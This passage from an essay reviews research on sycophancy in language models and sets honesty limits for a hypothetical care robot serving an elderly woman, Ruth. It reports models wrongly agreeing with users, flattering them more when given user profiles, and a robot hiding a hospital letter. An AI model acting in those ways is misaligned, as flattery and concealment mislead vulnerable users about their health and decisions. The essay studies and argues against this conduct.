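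Such measurements depend on the method used. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a test in which ten models changed 46% of their answers on average when asked only "are you sure?", and another in which phrasing the user's view as a question instead of an assertion substantially changed the result. It also repeats a warning that researchers typically rely on automated judges without checking them against human opinion. Conlon and Schwardmann checked theirs and found a strong correlation with human ratings.

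Stored knowledge about a user tends to make sycophancy worse. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and tested how models answered requests for advice with and without this background. Summaries of the user increased overly agreeable answers by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference in GPT 5.1.

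In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted only agreement that was wrong in the circumstances, such as endorsing a false claim. Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised such agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini, while someone else's profile made little difference. Even without a profile, models wrongly agreed 34% of the time with users who signalled that they were not open to disagreement, compared with 14% for users who were open to it. The profiles were synthetic, so these are not rates for real users. But Ruth's robot would need this kind of profile to follow Indurkhya's advice. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that OpenAI was exploring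 more personalisation after it withdrew the flattering update.

Removing ratings from training would not be enough to fix this. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models. Most of it was present before the models learned which answers people preferred, and that stage increased it in only four of nine comparisons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people's choices in three large datasets favoured validating answers only modestly, and often when the user was right.

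They also found that training a model to show desirable qualities can make it agree more often with users who are wrong. They asked a model to write marking schemes for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The scheme for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". Training a small model on 20 such schemes produced about 3 percentage points more wrongful agreement than training it on their opposites. The researchers had picked these qualities because they seemed likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen ones gave mixed results. Still, by training Ruth's robot to be supportive, a company could unintentionally make it more likely to agree with her when she is wrong.

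### What Ruth enjoys, endorses and has agreed to

The evidence on whether people want flattery is mixed. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering version were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who did not. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more eager to use it again.

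Conlon and Schwardmann found less to worry about. Their 1,500 participants made economic and social decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give away, some after talking to a chatbot and some without one. The ordinary chatbot favoured whatever people were already inclined to do, but it still brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. A more flattering version had a weaker effect, and people found that version slightly less useful and enjoyable.

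The studies are compatible because they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with no flattery, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared having a chatbot with not having one, and ordinary flattery with more flattery. People may also find it easier to discount flattery about an investment than about a quarrel with a friend. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users correct for the slant they expect. People who rarely used AI benefited less, which is a concern for someone like Ruth, who has her first robot.

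Enjoyment is therefore an unreliable guide to what a user wants from a robot. If Kim and colleagues' ice-cream robot had learned only from people's engagement, it would have kept pulling the cone away, regardless of how that affected their trust. Ruth's robot could instead follow what she would endorse on reflection or what she agreed to beforehand.

| Guide | How the robot would find out | How it can mislead |
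| --- | --- | --- |
| What Ruth enjoys now | Smiles, ratings and time spent talking | She may enjoy a falsehood because she believes it |
| What she would endorse on reflection | Asking her later, when she knows all the facts | She may excuse what she can no longer change |
| What she agreed to beforehand | Her own instructions | She may have misjudged how she would feel |

To learn what Ruth endorses, the robot has to tell her what it did. If it hides a letter from the hospital and she never finds out, her good mood that evening is no evidence that she approves. It could say a week later, "On Tuesday I waited until your sister arrived before I mentioned the letter. Was that right?" Her answer is much better evidence than her mood, because she gives it knowing what happened. If the robot would never be willing to tell her about a particular deception, it has good reason to think that she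 would object to it.

Her wishes can also conflict. If Ruth asked in May for plain facts but says tonight that she can't face any more news, the robot should wait, unless delay would harm her. If she asked in May for her doctor to handle bad news but now asks outright what the letter says, her earlier instruction should not bind her. (A person who can no longer understand the choice is a different case, and needs instructions from before the illness.)

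### Limits on what the robot may learn

Learning should change the robot's timing, tone and level of detail, and who gives the news. It should not change whether the robot tells the truth about things that matter. The simplest way to ensure this is to remove some options before the robot calculates anything, so that no amount of approval can make them worthwhile. At least five limits seem justified:

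- **No falsehoods about health, medicine, money or safety.** Ruth may ask not to hear something, but her fondness for good news never permits the robot to invent any. The model developers' own rules against white lies are stricter still.
- **No permission from behaviour alone.** A smile after a vague answer does not authorise the robot to mislead her. Only her explicit instruction can allow a pretence, as when Edith tells the cat to say that it loves her.
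- **No transfer from small matters to grave ones.** The robot may learn from card games how she likes to play cards.
- **No reward for approval or time spent.** The maker should also test the robot separately on the most suggestible users. If it misled 2% of users in every conversation and nobody else, the average rate would be only 2%.
- **No secret profile.** Ruth should be able to read what the robot has recorded about her, correct it and delete it. Her family should not be able to change it without her consent while she can decide for herself.

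The robot also has to keep the profile from affecting what it treats as true. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that systems may need to exclude user profiles when a task calls for correction. In Ruth's robot, one part could determine what is true and what she needs to know without access to her profile, and another could use the profile to choose the words. A final check would compare the finished sentence with the original facts. The robot may have learned to sit down with Ruth, mention her sister's visit and leave out the decimals, but if the letter reports that her blood pressure is dangerously high, the robot still has to tell her that it is dangerously high.
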